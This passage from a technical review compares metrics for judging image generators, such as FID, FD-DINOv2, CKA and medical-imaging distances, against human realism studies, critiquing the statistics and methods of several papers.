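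The study also included the two face generators that Kynkäänniemi and colleagues had compared by looking at samples, though not in exactly the same versions. The Projected GAN had a better FID than StyleGAN2 with ADA, 3.46 against 5.30, but people misjudged only 12.0 per cent of images in its test, compared with 21.5 per cent in StyleGAN2's. FD-DINOv2 ranked StyleGAN2 higher, as people did, with a score of 515 against 592 for the Projected GAN.

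The tie on portraits is weak evidence about diffusion models, because only one of the nine face generators, LDM, was a diffusion model. Stein and colleagues also could not reproduce LDM's published FID of 4.98. They measured 8.11 and never found the reason for the difference.

Sampling settings could also have favoured diffusion models elsewhere. The GANs ran without truncation, a setting that would have made their images more realistic but less varied. Several of the ImageNet diffusion models used guidance, which has a similar effect. But the plain ADM had no guidance and still fooled people more often than any GAN or transformer on ImageNet, so guidance cannot explain all of the diffusion models' lead.

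### Agreement by encoder and dataset

The table shows the correlation Stein and colleagues reported between the Fréchet distance and the human error rate, with the number of generators in brackets. A correlation of −1 would mean perfect agreement. An asterisk marks values that do not meet their standard for a strong correlation (|r| ≥ 0.5 and p ≤ 0.05).

| Encoder | CIFAR-10 (13) | ImageNet (11) | FFHQ faces (9) | Bedrooms (8) |
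|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-V3 | −0.96 | +0.37* | −0.61* | −0.15* |
| SwAV | −0.95 | −0.16* | −0.63* | −0.52* |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | −0.98 | −0.70 | −0.72 | −0.96 |
| DreamSim | −0.95 | −0.01* | −0.74 | −0.90 |
| DINOv2 | −0.98 | −0.77 | −0.48* | −0.92 |
| MAE | −0.75 | −0.70 | −0.76 | −0.80 |

On CIFAR-10, FID matched human judgement as well as nearly all of its replacements did. The wide range of quality among the 13 generators contributes to this agreement, since five had human error rates below 21 per cent. But FID's correlation is still −0.87 among the eight best generators, so the agreement does not depend only on separating the bad generators from the rest.

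On ImageNet, only CLIP ViT-L/14, MAE and DINOv2 meet the standard. SwAV and DreamSim show almost no correlation with human judgement. The correlation for data2vec is −0.57, just short of significance, and for ConvNeXt it is −0.46. The correlations for Inception-V3 and SimCLRv2 (+0.52) have the wrong sign. The strongly guided DiT causes this for Inception-V3. Without that model, the Inception-V3 correlation is −0.03, still no better than chance.

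Training on human judgements of similarity therefore did not make DreamSim good at scoring ImageNet generators. Self-supervision was not sufficient either, since SwAV and SimCLRv2 failed on the same images. SwAV also missed the standard on portraits and bedrooms. This weakens the case that Morozov and colleagues made for it, because they had recommended self-supervised features for those kinds of image.

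Network size mattered for CLIP. On ImageNet, Stein and colleagues report a much smaller correlation for CLIP-B/32 than for the larger versions, but give no figure. CLIP-B/32 is the version that Betzalel and colleagues had used. Different training images cannot fully explain the gap, because among CLIP networks trained on the same two billion captioned images, the two smaller ones also did much worse than the two larger ones. The comparison did not include the exact CLIP network used in CMMD.

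DINOv2's weak result on portraits is visible in individual scores. Efficient-vdVAE, a variational autoencoder (an older type of generator), and StyleGAN2 with ADA had almost the same FD-DINOv2 (514 and 515), but their human error rates were 8.8 and 21.5 per cent. InsGen, a GAN, fooled people second most often but ranked sixth of nine by FD-DINOv2.

Inception-V3's stronger correlation on portraits depends on one very poor generator, so it is no reason to prefer Inception-V3. Efficient-vdVAE had an FID of 34.88, while no other face generator exceeded 9.02. Without Efficient-vdVAE, the correlation weakens from −0.61 to −0.24 for Inception-V3 and from −0.48 to −0.33 for DINOv2. Over all nine generators, both have a rank correlation of about −0.4, so neither gave a useful ranking of these face generators.

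### Mostly a difference between types of generator

DINOv2's correlation of −0.77 on ImageNet does not depend on any one generator in this way. It is still −0.75 without the strongly guided DiT and −0.71 without BigGAN, which has by far the highest FD-DINOv2.

The correlation between FD-DINOv2 and human error rate depends on the gap between diffusion models and the rest. All six diffusion models have a lower FD-DINOv2 and a higher human error rate than any of the five other generators. The correlation is only −0.42 among the diffusion models and −0.15 among the others. Neither value is significant with so few models, and noise in the human scores makes both harder to interpret. Several diffusion models had error rates within a few percentage points of one another, with standard errors of 1 to 2 points each.

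FD-DINOv2 therefore corrected a large error in FID, which had ranked StyleGAN-XL and GigaGAN ahead of most diffusion models. The ImageNet results are much weaker evidence that FD-DINOv2 can choose the better of two diffusion models. On bedrooms, however, it ranked the three diffusion models in the same order as people did, and its ranking of all eight generators differed from theirs only by one swap between neighbours.

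### The distance mattered less than the encoder

Stein and colleagues also replaced the Fréchet distance with KID's kernel distance. The two distances ranked the generators in nearly the same way with most encoders, and the team concluded that the Fréchet distance works well with a suitable encoder. They also tried an approximation to the sliced Wasserstein distance, which depended less on sample size but did not correlate well with human judgement.

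The Fréchet distance also needs fewer images with DINOv2. In a test on images from DiT, the DINOv2 version had the same relative error with 20,000 images as FID had with 50,000. The study still used 50,000 images throughout, to stay consistent with earlier work.

Precision was much less useful than the Fréchet distance. It is meant to measure fidelity, so it should rise with the human error rate, but on CIFAR-10 the correlation between them was −0.70 in the DINOv2 feature space. Residual Flow had the highest precision of the 13 CIFAR-10 generators (0.87) but was the least realistic, with people misjudging only 8.8 per cent of images in its test.

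A possible cause is hubness, which *GICDM* (Salvy, Talbot and Thirion, 2026) aims to correct. In a high-dimensional feature space, a few points are among the nearest neighbours of many others, even when the images have little in common, and many points are not among the nearest neighbours of any other point. Generated images can then appear closer to real images than the real images are to each other, which distorts measures like precision. Salvy and colleagues report that their correction brings such measures closer to human judgement.

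### What the heatmaps highlight

To see which parts of an image affect the distance, Stein and colleagues adapted the heatmaps that Kynkäänniemi and colleagues had made for FID. They confirmed that Inception-V3's heatmaps mostly missed the face in portraits. In bedrooms, the heatmaps highlighted a single object. ConvNeXt's heatmaps had similar problems, despite its newer architecture and training on more categories.

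SwAV's heatmaps often missed important parts of the image, and they were the most similar to the classifiers' heatmaps of any self-supervised encoder's. CLIP's heatmaps concentrated on the main objects, such as beds, or on the eyes and lips in portraits. Stein and colleagues suspect this is because CLIP was trained on captions. DINOv2's heatmaps covered the structure of the whole image but still emphasised the important objects. MAE's and data2vec's heatmaps spread over textures and shapes. The heatmap method did not suit DreamSim, which joins the outputs of several networks.

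A second analysis supports this description of MAE. Stein and colleagues measured how varied the images in each ImageNet category were, once from the raw pixels and once from each encoder's features. The correlation between the two measures was 0.42 for MAE, 0.07 for DINOv2 and 0.03 for CLIP. MAE's features therefore have more in common with raw pixels, while DINOv2's and CLIP's depend more on what the image shows.

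Stein and colleagues prefer DINOv2's heatmaps because they balance important objects with the rest of the scene. This is reasonable, but the heatmaps do not predict agreement with people. CLIP and MAE had very different heatmaps but the same correlation on ImageNet, and DINOv2 had the weakest correlation in the table on portraits. As in the earlier heatmaps, the colours do not show whether a region raises or lowers the distance. Stein and colleagues reversed the colours for four encoders because the results seemed to make more sense that way.

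### Could diversity explain the disagreement?

People in this test judged only realism, while FID also measures diversity. If the diffusion models produced realistic but repetitive images, FID could have been right to mark them down. Stein and colleagues checked this with the Vendi score, which estimates how many truly different images a set contains. For n images, it starts from an n × n table K of the similarities between them, where each image has a similarity of 1 with itself. If λ₁ to λ_n are the eigenvalues of K/n, the score is

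Vendi = exp(−Σ_i λ_i log λ_i)

For two images with similarity s, the eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. The score is 1 for identical images (s = 1), about 1.75 when s = 0.5, and 2 when s = 0.

Stein and colleagues ran DiT at guidance strengths of 1.5 and 4. Guidance pushes a diffusion model towards typical examples of the requested category, and the images made at the stronger setting were visibly more alike. With DINOv2 features, the average Vendi score within a category was 15.9 for real photographs, 14.2 for DiT at 1.5 and 5.6 for DiT at 4. The stronger setting also scored lower with every other encoder.

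The score was misleading when calculated over all categories at once. With Inception-V3 features, the ordinary DiT scored 89 and the strongly guided one scored 130, probably because stronger guidance makes the categories more distinct. Stein and colleagues therefore relied on the scores within categories.

These scores did not explain FID's disagreement with people. People found GigaGAN less realistic than all six diffusion models, and its diversity was much further from that of real photographs than most of theirs was. Yet its FID of 4.16 was better than that of every diffusion model except the ordinary DiT.

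This argument is convincing for ImageNet, though it measures diversity with the same encoder that the paper recommends. Portraits and bedrooms have no categories, so the analysis does not cover them. Judging by recall, diversity does not explain the bedroom results either. In the DINOv2 feature space, recall was 0.23 for the Projected GAN and 0.75 for ADM, although the two had nearly the same FID. On portraits, diversity may partly explain why FD-DINOv2 ranked StyleGAN2-ADA and InsGen lower than people did, since their recalls were only 0.06 and 0.13, against 0.44 for LDM. However, Stein and colleagues warn that recall also reflects things other than diversity.

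FID ranked the strongly guided DiT last, while FD-DINOv2 ranked it second of 11, behind only the ordinary DiT. As measured by the Vendi score, the strongly guided model's images had almost two thirds less variety within a category than real photographs. FD-DINOv2 therefore matches human judgements better partly because it gives less weight to diversity, which the observers were not asked to judge. Stein and colleagues acknowledge that it emphasises fidelity over diversity. Someone who needs varied images might reasonably prefer FID's ranking of this model.

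### Did people mistake unusual images for fakes?

If people take unusual images for fakes, a generator with varied output would get an unfairly low human error rate. To test whether they do, Stein and colleagues used the 2,000 real images from each dataset, each judged by about 13 people. They compared the share of people who called an image fake with its rarity score. This score is the radius of the smallest sphere that contains the image, among spheres drawn around real images as for precision. A high score means the image lies in a sparse part of the feature space.

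On ImageNet and FFHQ, the two were unrelated, with correlations between −0.03 and 0.01. They were weakly related on bedrooms (about 0.1 with either Inception-V3 or DINOv2 features) and on CIFAR-10 (0.28 with Inception-V3 and 0.06 with DINOv2). Stein and colleagues attribute this to flaws in the datasets. Some of the "real" bedrooms were computer-rendered scenes, which people correctly found suspicious.

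The relation was no longer significant without the 6 per cent of real bedroom images that people most often called fake. Removing images according to people's answers would weaken almost any correlation with those answers, so this result proves less than it seems to. But the original correlations were too small to account for the large differences between generators.

### Copied training images

A generator could also do well by reproducing its training photographs. They would fool people, and their Fréchet distance from the training set would be close to zero. Stein and colleagues therefore searched the generated images for copies. For each one, they found the nearest training image by comparing pixels and calculated

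ℓ = (distance to the nearest training image) / (average distance from that training image to its own nearest neighbours)

If a generated image is 2 units from its nearest training image, and that training image is on average 10 units from its own neighbours in the training set, the ratio ℓ is 0.2, which suggests a copy. Dividing by the average distance keeps plain images, which have many close neighbours, from looking like copies. The cut-off has to be set by hand for each dataset.

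Most of the CIFAR-10 generators had copied some training images almost exactly. Stein and colleagues found no conclusive evidence of such copies for the other three datasets. They did find looser reconstructions of training images on ImageNet and bedrooms, but these made up less than 0.5 per cent of DiT's output. Copying is therefore unlikely to explain the good FD-DINOv2 scores on the larger datasets, although the search could miss images assembled from parts of several photographs.

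Three automatic measures meant to detect copying proved unreliable. The first, AuthPct, counts a generated image as a copy if it is closer to a training image than that training image is to its nearest neighbour in the training set. The second, the C_T score, should be strongly negative when a generator copies. The third, based on the feature likelihood score, barely changed in a controlled test even as the generated images became closer and closer copies.

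AuthPct and the C_T score responded correctly in that test, but they also reacted to things other than copying. Replacing the training set with test images, which the generators were not trained on and could not have copied, hardly changed either measure's results.

A simple two-dimensional simulation with five clusters of data showed how such errors arise. A generator that copied the training points scored −25.3 on C_T. One that produced only the cluster centres scored −16.1, although it had copied nothing. AuthPct classified 59 per cent of fresh samples from the true distribution as copies. Stein and colleagues modified the C_T score to stop it confusing lost variety with copying, but even this version did not closely follow the share of copied images on CIFAR-10. They recommend searching for copies directly, despite the labour involved.

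### How strong is the case for DINOv2?

The abstract says that "no existing metric strongly correlates with human evaluations", but the paper recommends FD-DINOv2 because it correlates well with them. The two statements are consistent if "existing" refers to the metrics in common use in 2023, which mostly relied on Inception-V3. The main text limits the claim to such metrics and makes an exception for CIFAR-10.

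Even then, the claim holds only if it means that no metric works on every dataset. Spatial FID, which uses an earlier layer of Inception-V3, had a correlation of −0.71 with human error rates on portraits, which meets the paper's standard, but only −0.14 on ImageNet and −0.06 on bedrooms. FD-DINOv2 does not meet the standard on every dataset either. The paper says in its introduction that DINOv2 "solves" the disagreement with people, but says more accurately in its conclusion that it mostly does.

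CLIP ViT-L/14 and MAE meet the paper's own standard on all four datasets, while DINOv2 does not. DINOv2 has the strongest correlation on ImageNet, which Stein and colleagues consider particularly important because it is the most complex of the four. But eleven generators are too few to distinguish DINOv2's correlation of −0.77 from CLIP's −0.70. The usual 95 per cent confidence interval runs from −0.94 to −0.32 for DINOv2 and from −0.92 to −0.17 for CLIP. Stein and colleagues also chose DINOv2 from nine encoders using the same generators they used to report its performance, which tends to make the chosen encoder look better than it is.

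DINOv2 has a clearer lead when Stein and colleagues combine the 28 generators for ImageNet, portraits and bedrooms. Its correlation is −0.75, against −0.52 for DreamSim, −0.49 for CLIP, −0.43 for MAE and −0.24 for Inception-V3. However, the calculation appears to treat distances between sets of bedrooms as comparable with distances between sets of faces. An encoder can do badly just because its distances are larger for one dataset than for another. Researchers normally compare generators on the same dataset, so the correlations for each dataset are more relevant to them.

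The choice of generators put FID at a disadvantage. For each dataset, Stein and colleagues included the leading models by FID, using the version and settings of each that gave the lowest FID. Generators selected by a score differ less in that score, which usually weakens its correlation with anything else. FD-DINOv2 did not have this disadvantage, because hardly anyone had tuned a generator for it in 2023. Its advantage over FID could shrink as more researchers benchmark with it.

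All 41 generators date from 2023 or earlier, and none made images from text prompts. The best ImageNet model had a human error rate of only 33 per cent, so the study is little help in choosing between generators whose images people can hardly tell from photographs. Stein and colleagues also leave open whether the results apply to medical or astronomical images.

Within these limits, the evidence against relying on Inception-V3 is much stronger than the evidence for any one replacement. On ImageNet and bedrooms, FID was practically unrelated to what people found realistic, while scores from three very different encoders matched human judgements fairly well. Researchers who follow the recommendation to use DINOv2 must also choose a version. The smallest matched human judgements less well on ImageNet, but the other three gave very similar results. On one graphics card, encoding 50,000 images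 took about 4 minutes with the base version, 15 with the large one and 85 with the largest. Stein and colleagues suggest using the base version during training and the large one for final results. They did not compare versions with register tokens, and *GPIC* leaves a human study of these to future work.

Changing the encoder also does not remove the limits of the Fréchet distance. Vashist and colleagues call FD-DINOv2 only a bit more reliable than FID. They compared DiT, run for 50 steps, with IMM, a faster generator run for 4 steps. IMM scored better on FD-DINOv2, but DiT scored better on their separate measures of fidelity (62.20 against 67.01) and coverage (54.82 against 55.63), where lower is better for both. The comparison shows that the metrics conflict, but not that FD-DINOv2 disagrees with human judgement, because nobody asked people which images looked more real.

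## A comparison of encoders that also changed the distance

Stein and colleagues kept the Fréchet distance and looked for a better encoder. In the same year, Yang and colleagues proposed averaging the scores from six encoders and replacing the Fréchet distance with a similarity measure called centered kernel alignment (CKA). Their scores matched the answers of 100 human raters almost perfectly. But Stein and colleagues objected to how Yang and colleagues had questioned the raters, and the two studies' human results conflict.

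### Choosing six encoders

Yang and colleagues began with twelve networks. Six were convolutional: Inception-V3, ConvNeXt, RepVGG, SwAV, and ResNet versions of CLIP and of MoCo, a self-supervised method. Five were vision transformers: ViT, DeiT, Swin, and transformer versions of CLIP and MoCo. The last, ResMLP, used neither design. At a reviewer's request, they added gMLP and MLP-Mixer, which are similar to ResMLP.

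Yang and colleagues first compared the encoders' heatmaps, because they thought every part of an image must look right and a score that covers more of the image is more dependable. The transformers' heatmaps covered wide areas, while the convolutional networks' concentrated on single objects. Narrow focus was a reason to drop gMLP and MLP-Mixer, but they kept three convolutional networks with the same fault because they thought convolutional networks and transformers complemented each other.

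Most of the rejections came from Kynkäänniemi and colleagues' class-matching test, in which a sound score should barely change. The table shows how much the Fréchet distance changed for some of the networks.

| Encoder | Faces | ImageNet | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-V3 | −5.7% | −3.6% | Rejected |
| ResMLP | −3.8% | −8.4% | Rejected |
| Swin | −2.0% | −6.6% | Rejected |
| DeiT | −1.6% | −4.0% | Rejected |
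| RepVGG | 0.0% | −1.2% | Kept |
| ConvNeXt | +0.2% | +0.1% | Kept |
| CLIP (transformer) | 0.0% | 0.0% | Kept |

The standard for passing an encoder is not entirely consistent. RepVGG passed, although its fall on ImageNet was nearly three times the spread between repeated measurements and almost as large as the 1.4 per cent fall for which gMLP was rejected. A fall on ImageNet is also not clearly a fault, because the categories matter there. The result can depend on the distance as well. With KID's kernel distance, DeiT's score for faces got worse after class matching instead of better.

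Finally, Yang and colleagues passed 10,000 ImageNet pictures through the networks to find which networks represented them similarly. They dropped the ResNet versions of CLIP and MoCo as redundant, which left ConvNeXt, RepVGG, SwAV, ViT, and the transformer versions of CLIP and MoCo. Of these, ConvNeXt, RepVGG and ViT had been trained on category labels. None of the tests that eliminated encoders used human judgement.

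### What CKA compares

*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019), by Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, popularised CKA as a way to compare neural networks. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) defines CKA as a similarity between two representations of the same dataset. Individual features in two networks do not correspond, so CKA compares which images have similar representations in each network.

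For n images, let K be the n × n table of similarities between their feature vectors in one network, with entries K_ij = k(x_i, x_j) for some kernel k. Let L be the same table for the other network. The matrix H = I − (1/n)11ᵀ, where 1 is a column of n ones, centres a table by subtracting its row and column averages. Then

HSIC(K, L) = Tr(KHLH) / (n − 1)²

CKA = HSIC(K, L) / √(HSIC(K, K) × HSIC(L, L))

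HSIC, the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, is large when images that are alike in one table are also alike in the other. The division puts CKA on a scale from 0 to 1. *RL's Razor* (2025) writes the same ratio as the inner product of the centred tables divided by the product of their lengths, which makes CKA the cosine of the angle between the two tables.

Yang and colleagues score a generator by comparing one encoder's features for real and generated images. They apply a softmax to the features, use a Gaussian kernel, and multiply the result by 100. But the formula assumes that row i of the two feature tables describes the same image, and no generated image corresponds to a particular real one.

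For example, with one feature and the kernel k(x, y) = xy, CKA is the square of Pearson's correlation. If three real images have the feature values 1, 2 and 3, and three generated images have the same values in the same order, CKA is 1. Listing the generated images in the order 2, 1, 3 lowers CKA to 0.25, although the set has not changed. If their values are instead 11, 12 and 13, CKA is 1 again, although no generated image is close to a real one. The Fréchet distance is 0 in the first two cases and 100 in the third.

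A Gaussian kernel also ignores a constant shift, because it depends only on differences between vectors. CKA is therefore insensitive to a shift in the average of the features that enter the kernel, whereas CMMD mainly measures that shift. In their replies to the reviewers, *Rebuttal for "Revisiting the Evaluation of Image Synthesis with GANs"*, Yang and colleagues write that CKA equals 1 only if the two sets coincide. That cannot be right, because CKA is also invariant to rotation and scaling, which they list as an advantage.

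HSIC measures dependence, and separately drawn real and generated images are independent. With enough images, the formula should therefore give a score near zero even for a perfect generator. But the published scores are nearly all between 60 and 100, and they hardly change between 5,000 and 500,000 generated images. The real and generated sets also differ in size, so their two tables could not be multiplied together.

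The calculation must therefore include a step that the formula leaves out. Perhaps the tables compare features instead of images, since features do correspond when both sets pass through the same encoder. The paper's abstract fits this reading, because it describes CKA as comparing "two internal data correlations", but the rebuttal's estimate of the computation required doesn't fit, because it is based on the number of images.

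### Sample size and averaging

Yang and colleagues present CKA's stability as an advantage. The Fréchet distance kept improving until they had generated about 100,000 images, while CKA was already steady at 5,000. CKA therefore needs fewer images, but its stability doesn't show that it is accurate.

The Gaussian kernel and the softmax were chosen partly because they spread the scores out. For three versions of InsGen, a GAN, trained on 2,000, 10,000 and 140,000 portraits, a linear kernel gave scores of 99.83, 99.93 and 99.98, while the Gaussian kernel gave 95.72, 98.65 and 99.10. With both kernels, the versions trained on more portraits scored higher, as expected.

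Unlike the Fréchet distance, CKA always lies between 0 and 100, so Yang and colleagues average it over the six encoders. The encoders still influence the average unequally, because some vary more than others between generators. Among five face generators, RepVGG's scores vary by 6.0 points, ConvNeXt's by 2.2 and SwAV's by 0.3. RepVGG and ConvNeXt, both ImageNet classifiers, therefore largely determine how the generators' averages differ on faces, the images on which Inception-V3 had been least trustworthy.

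### What 100 raters preferred

In the rating task, 100 people judged whether randomly generated images were photo-realistic. A generator's score is the share of its images that they judged photo-realistic. The main text gives the number of images as 5,000, while the appendix mentions 2,000. The table shows the rank correlation between these ratings and each metric, calculated from the published scores. The sign of FID is reversed so that 1 means perfect agreement.

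| Images | Generators | FID | Average CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 12 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| FFHQ faces | 5 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Churches | 5 | 0.70 | 1.00 |

CKA reproduced the human ranking on all three datasets, apart from a few ties in the ratings. FID also did well, so the case for CKA over FID depends on three pairs of generators.

For those pairs, Yang and colleagues added a side-by-side task in which participants saw 16 images from two generators and chose the more realistic set. Each comparison appeared four times in shuffled order, and a two-two split counted as no preference.

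| Pair | FID | Average CKA | Rated photo-realistic | Side-by-side preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projected GAN / StyleGAN2, faces | 3.39 / 3.66 | 91.41 / 91.61 | 39% / 45% | 45% / 55% |
| Projected GAN / Aided-GAN, churches | 1.59 / 1.72 | 89.34 / 91.14 | 72% / 77% | 43% / 57% |
| IC-GAN / class-conditional IC-GAN, ImageNet | 15.60 / 7.50 | 81.37 / 81.33 | 32% / 31% | 50% / 50% |

The IC-GAN case is the most striking. Giving the generator a category to draw halved its FID but did not make the images look more realistic to people. The conditional version may match ImageNet's mix of categories better, which raters judging realism would not notice. The other two preferences, 55 to 45 and 57 to 43, are modest and could easily arise by chance if each of the 100 participants counted once.

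It is also unclear whether the better agreement with human judgement came from CKA or from the encoders. One reviewer asked for experiments that separated the two, and Yang and colleagues pointed to their existing results. They had reported Fréchet distances from the six encoders for only three of the rated generators, BigGAN, BigGAN-deep and StyleGAN-XL. The distances from all six encoders ranked these as people did, but so did FID. It would have been more informative to test CKA with Inception-V3 features, and the Fréchet distance with the new encoders on the three disputed pairs. A new distance was probably unnecessary for faces, since FD-CLIP and FD-DINOv2 had each ranked a StyleGAN2 above a Projected GAN in other studies.

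### The dispute over the questions

Stein and colleagues criticise a concurrent human study by Yang and colleagues. They object that its raters had no training period and were unfamiliar with the generators' training images. They also consider "photo-realistic" more ambiguous and more open to response bias than a choice between real and generated. In the side-by-side task, a single image could decide the verdict on a whole set.

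The objection about bias is serious, because a lenient rater who accepts every image gives every generator 100 per cent in the rating task. In Stein and colleagues' test, half the images are real, so the same rater would have an error rate of 50 per cent on every generator, which is easy to recognise. Yang and colleagues describe no real photographs in their rating task, so nobody can tell what percentage real ones would have received.

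In the study's defence, Yang and colleagues averaged their ratings over all 100 participants, while Stein and colleagues had ten times as many in total but only about 25 for each generator. According to the rebuttal, comparable studies often used about 50 people, and sometimes far fewer. Repeating each comparison four times also filters out careless votes, although it cannot help if people consistently misunderstand the question. A set of images can also reveal repetition that nobody would notice in single pictures, which matters for a metric meant to compare whole distributions.

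Untrained raters may also be closer to ordinary viewers. That is an advantage if a metric should predict casual impressions, but it may not be if the metric should predict how well people can detect fakes.

### The human answers conflict

The two studies have six ImageNet generators in common. The table compares the share of generated images that people in each study accepted as photo-realistic or real.

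| Generator | Rated photo-realistic, Yang and colleagues | Taken for real, Stein and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| DiT | 67% | 30.7% |
| StyleGAN-XL | 67% | 16.2% |
| GigaGAN | 65% | 21.2% |
| ADM-G | 57% | 25.9% |
| BigGAN-deep | 55% | 16.1% |
| ADM | 45% | 27.9% |

The human scores in the two studies differ in level because the tasks differ, but their rankings of the six generators are also practically unrelated, with a rank correlation of 0.09. Yang and colleagues' ratings follow the order of the generators' published FIDs exactly, apart from a tie at the top. Because people judged the same generators differently in the two studies, the different choice of generators cannot be the whole reason why one study found that FID agreed well with people on ImageNet and the other found no relation.

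StyleGAN-XL and ADM account for most of the disagreement between the two studies. StyleGAN-XL clearly leads BigGAN-deep in one study but not in the other, which weakens the earlier evidence that its advantage on ImageNet was real. One possible explanation, which neither study tested, is that raters call a sharp, detailed image photo-realistic even when an object in it is malformed, while people trying to spot fakes look for the malformation.

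The conflict also led to opposite conclusions about the generators of 2023. Yang and colleagues judged that GANs offered a better trade-off, because StyleGAN-XL matched DiT's rating with a quarter of the parameters and produced images almost 60 times as fast. Stein and colleagues found diffusion models clearly more realistic. For judging which images pass for real, their test deserves more weight because it had correct answers, real photographs for comparison and published standard errors.

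### Different encoders for different reasons

Both studies favour a vision transformer trained with CLIP, though not the same version. Yang and colleagues also kept SwAV and ConvNeXt, which Stein and colleagues found unreliable. They did not test MAE or DINOv2, which appeared in the same month as the first version of their paper.

These choices need not contradict each other, because SwAV can pass the class-matching test and still miss the flaws people notice.

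The ranking of face generators can depend heavily on the encoder. The average CKA ranks StyleGAN-XL first of five, as Yang and colleagues' raters did, but CLIP features alone rank it fourth. CLIP ranks four of the designs, from best to worst, as InsGen, StyleGAN2, StyleGAN-XL and the Projected GAN. Stein and colleagues' participants put them in the same order, although their StyleGAN2 was trained with ADA, and CLIP separates the last two by only 0.02 points.

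An encoder can therefore disagree with one group of raters and agree with another, so calling one feature space the best requires saying which human judgement it should predict. Averaging the six encoders does not avoid this choice, because the average agrees with one group on StyleGAN-XL and disagrees with the other. The average is also slow to compute, taking about five hours on one graphics card for 50,000 images.

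## Medical scans and faces judged by people

ImageNet has no category for medical scans, so encoders trained on it may miss what matters to a radiologist. Some researchers have therefore replaced Inception-V3 with networks trained on medical images. In *Feature Extraction for Generative Medical Imaging Evaluation*, Woodland, Castelo and colleagues (2024) compared rankings from both kinds of network with expert opinion and concluded that networks trained on everyday photographs ranked generators more realistically. They also presented FD-SwAV as a viable alternative to FID for scans, but their data give little reason to prefer it over FID.

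### Sixteen generators of scans

Woodland and colleagues studied CT scans of the liver, chest X-rays, and MRI scans of the brain and heart. For each kind of scan, they trained StyleGAN2 four times, once in the ordinary way and once with each of three techniques for small datasets (ADA, APA and DiffAugment).

They then computed the Fréchet distance with eleven encoders. Four classifier designs, including Inception-V3, came in two versions, one trained on ImageNet and one on RadImageNet, a collection of 1.35 million labelled CT, MRI and ultrasound images. Comparing two versions of the same design isolates the effect of the training data better than comparing different networks. The other three encoders, SwAV, DINO and a Swin transformer, were trained on ImageNet photographs. SwAV and DINO did not use the labels.

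Five specialists with medical degrees judged 20 images for each generator, 10 real and 10 generated. They labeled each image as real or generated and rated its realism from 1 to 3. The realism gap is the average rating of the real images minus that of the generated ones. A good distance should rise with this gap, so a correlation of 1 is perfect agreement.

Across all 16 generators, FD-SwAV had a correlation of 0.475 with the realism gap (p = 0.064). Woodland and colleagues call this significant, although the p-value is above their stated threshold of 0.05. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from −0.03 to 0.79, which includes both no correlation and a strong one. They also singled out SwAV after seeing the results, as Stein and colleagues did with DINOv2. The correlation for FID, calculated from the published scores, is 0.36.

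Pooling the four kinds of scan is a more serious problem. In their reply to reviewers, Woodland and colleagues say that the correlation used the raw distances, which depend on the kind of scan as well as on the generator. They also published relative distances, which are the raw distances divided by the distance between two random halves of the real images. With the relative distances, the correlation between FD-SwAV and the realism gap changes from 0.47 to −0.47, which would mean that the experts preferred the generators with the worse scores.

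Ranking the generators separately for each kind of scan avoids this problem. The table shows the rank correlations, calculated from the published scores, between the realism gap and three of the distances.

| Scans | FID | FD-SwAV | FD with Inception-V3 trained on RadImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart MRI | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Liver CT | 0.8 | 0.8 | −0.4 |
| Chest X-ray | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Brain MRI | −0.4 | −0.8 | −0.3 |

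FD-SwAV and FID rank the generators identically for three of the four kinds of scan, and FD-SwAV does worse on the fourth. FD-SwAV's higher pooled correlation therefore does not come from better rankings within any kind of scan. SwAV also matched human judgement poorly on everyday photographs, so this study does not justify using it.

The brain scans are a doubtful test of any encoder. The realism gaps of the four generators ranged only from −0.08 to 0.08, so the experts saw practically no difference between them. Training was also unstable, and Woodland and colleagues report in their preprint that it diverged. The DiffAugment model had the best realism gap in the experts' judgement, but its FD-SwAV was 3.30, against 0.49 to 1.22 for the other three. One possible explanation is that this model had lost variety.

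### Did medical training make the encoders worse?

The clearest evidence against the RadImageNet encoders comes from the liver scans. The experts judged 34 per cent of the DiffAugment model's images to be real, compared with 10 to 24 per cent for the other three generators, and the DiffAugment model also had the smallest realism gap. All seven ImageNet encoders ranked this model first. Of the four RadImageNet encoders, three ranked it last and one ranked it third, even though RadImageNet contains about 300,000 CT scans.

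Experts disagreed about which models generate the best chest X-rays. Three radiologists looked at 35 generated X-rays from each model and ranked DiffAugment first, followed by ADA, the model without augmentation, and APA. All seven ImageNet encoders gave the same order as the radiologists, while the RadImageNet version of Inception-V3 put the model without augmentation first. A thoracic radiologist had noticed obviously distorted anatomy in several of that model's images. But the five specialists in the other test took 48 per cent of its images for real, compared with 32 per cent of ADA's. The specialists' answers agree slightly better with the RadImageNet ranking than with FID's.

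Such conflicts are unsurprising with panels this small. Each percentage comes from 50 answers, which gives a standard error of up to 7 percentage points, and more if each person's answers are correlated. On the liver scans, the difference between 34 and 10 per cent is too large to dismiss as noise, but the difference between 34 and 24 per cent could be noise.

Woodland and colleagues suggest that networks trained to detect disease focus on small regions and are therefore poor at evaluating whole images. RadImageNet also contains no chest X-rays or moving heart scans, and all its images come from a single facility. These explanations are plausible, but the study did not test them. Its results show that training on medical images does not guarantee a better metric, but they do not establish that ImageNet encoders are generally better for scans.

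All 16 generators were versions of StyleGAN2, which also limits the result. When a reviewer objected to this, the researchers replied that more models would have overburdened their experts, and that other generators would probably not change the results much because the distance is computed from images. The second argument is weak because FID's worst errors in the study by Stein and colleagues came from comparing GANs with diffusion models, and such errors cannot show up when every generator is a version of StyleGAN2.

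### Mammograms and tissue samples

*Fréchet Radiomic Distance (FRD)* (Konz, Osuala and colleagues, 2024) also compared RadImageNet features with expert opinion. Two breast radiologists and a surgical oncologist rated the realism of 90 synthetic mammograms, in six groups defined by view and source collection. Both FID and the Fréchet distance with RadImageNet features were larger for the groups that the doctors found more realistic, when they should have been smaller.

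Konz and colleagues propose replacing the neural network with 464 predefined measurements of brightness and texture. The resulting distance correlated with the ratings at about −0.65, where −1 would be perfect. This is not significant, because with six groups the correlation would have to reach about −0.81. The reference set also mixed all the views and collections, so a group's distance partly reflects how typical its view and collection are of that mixture.

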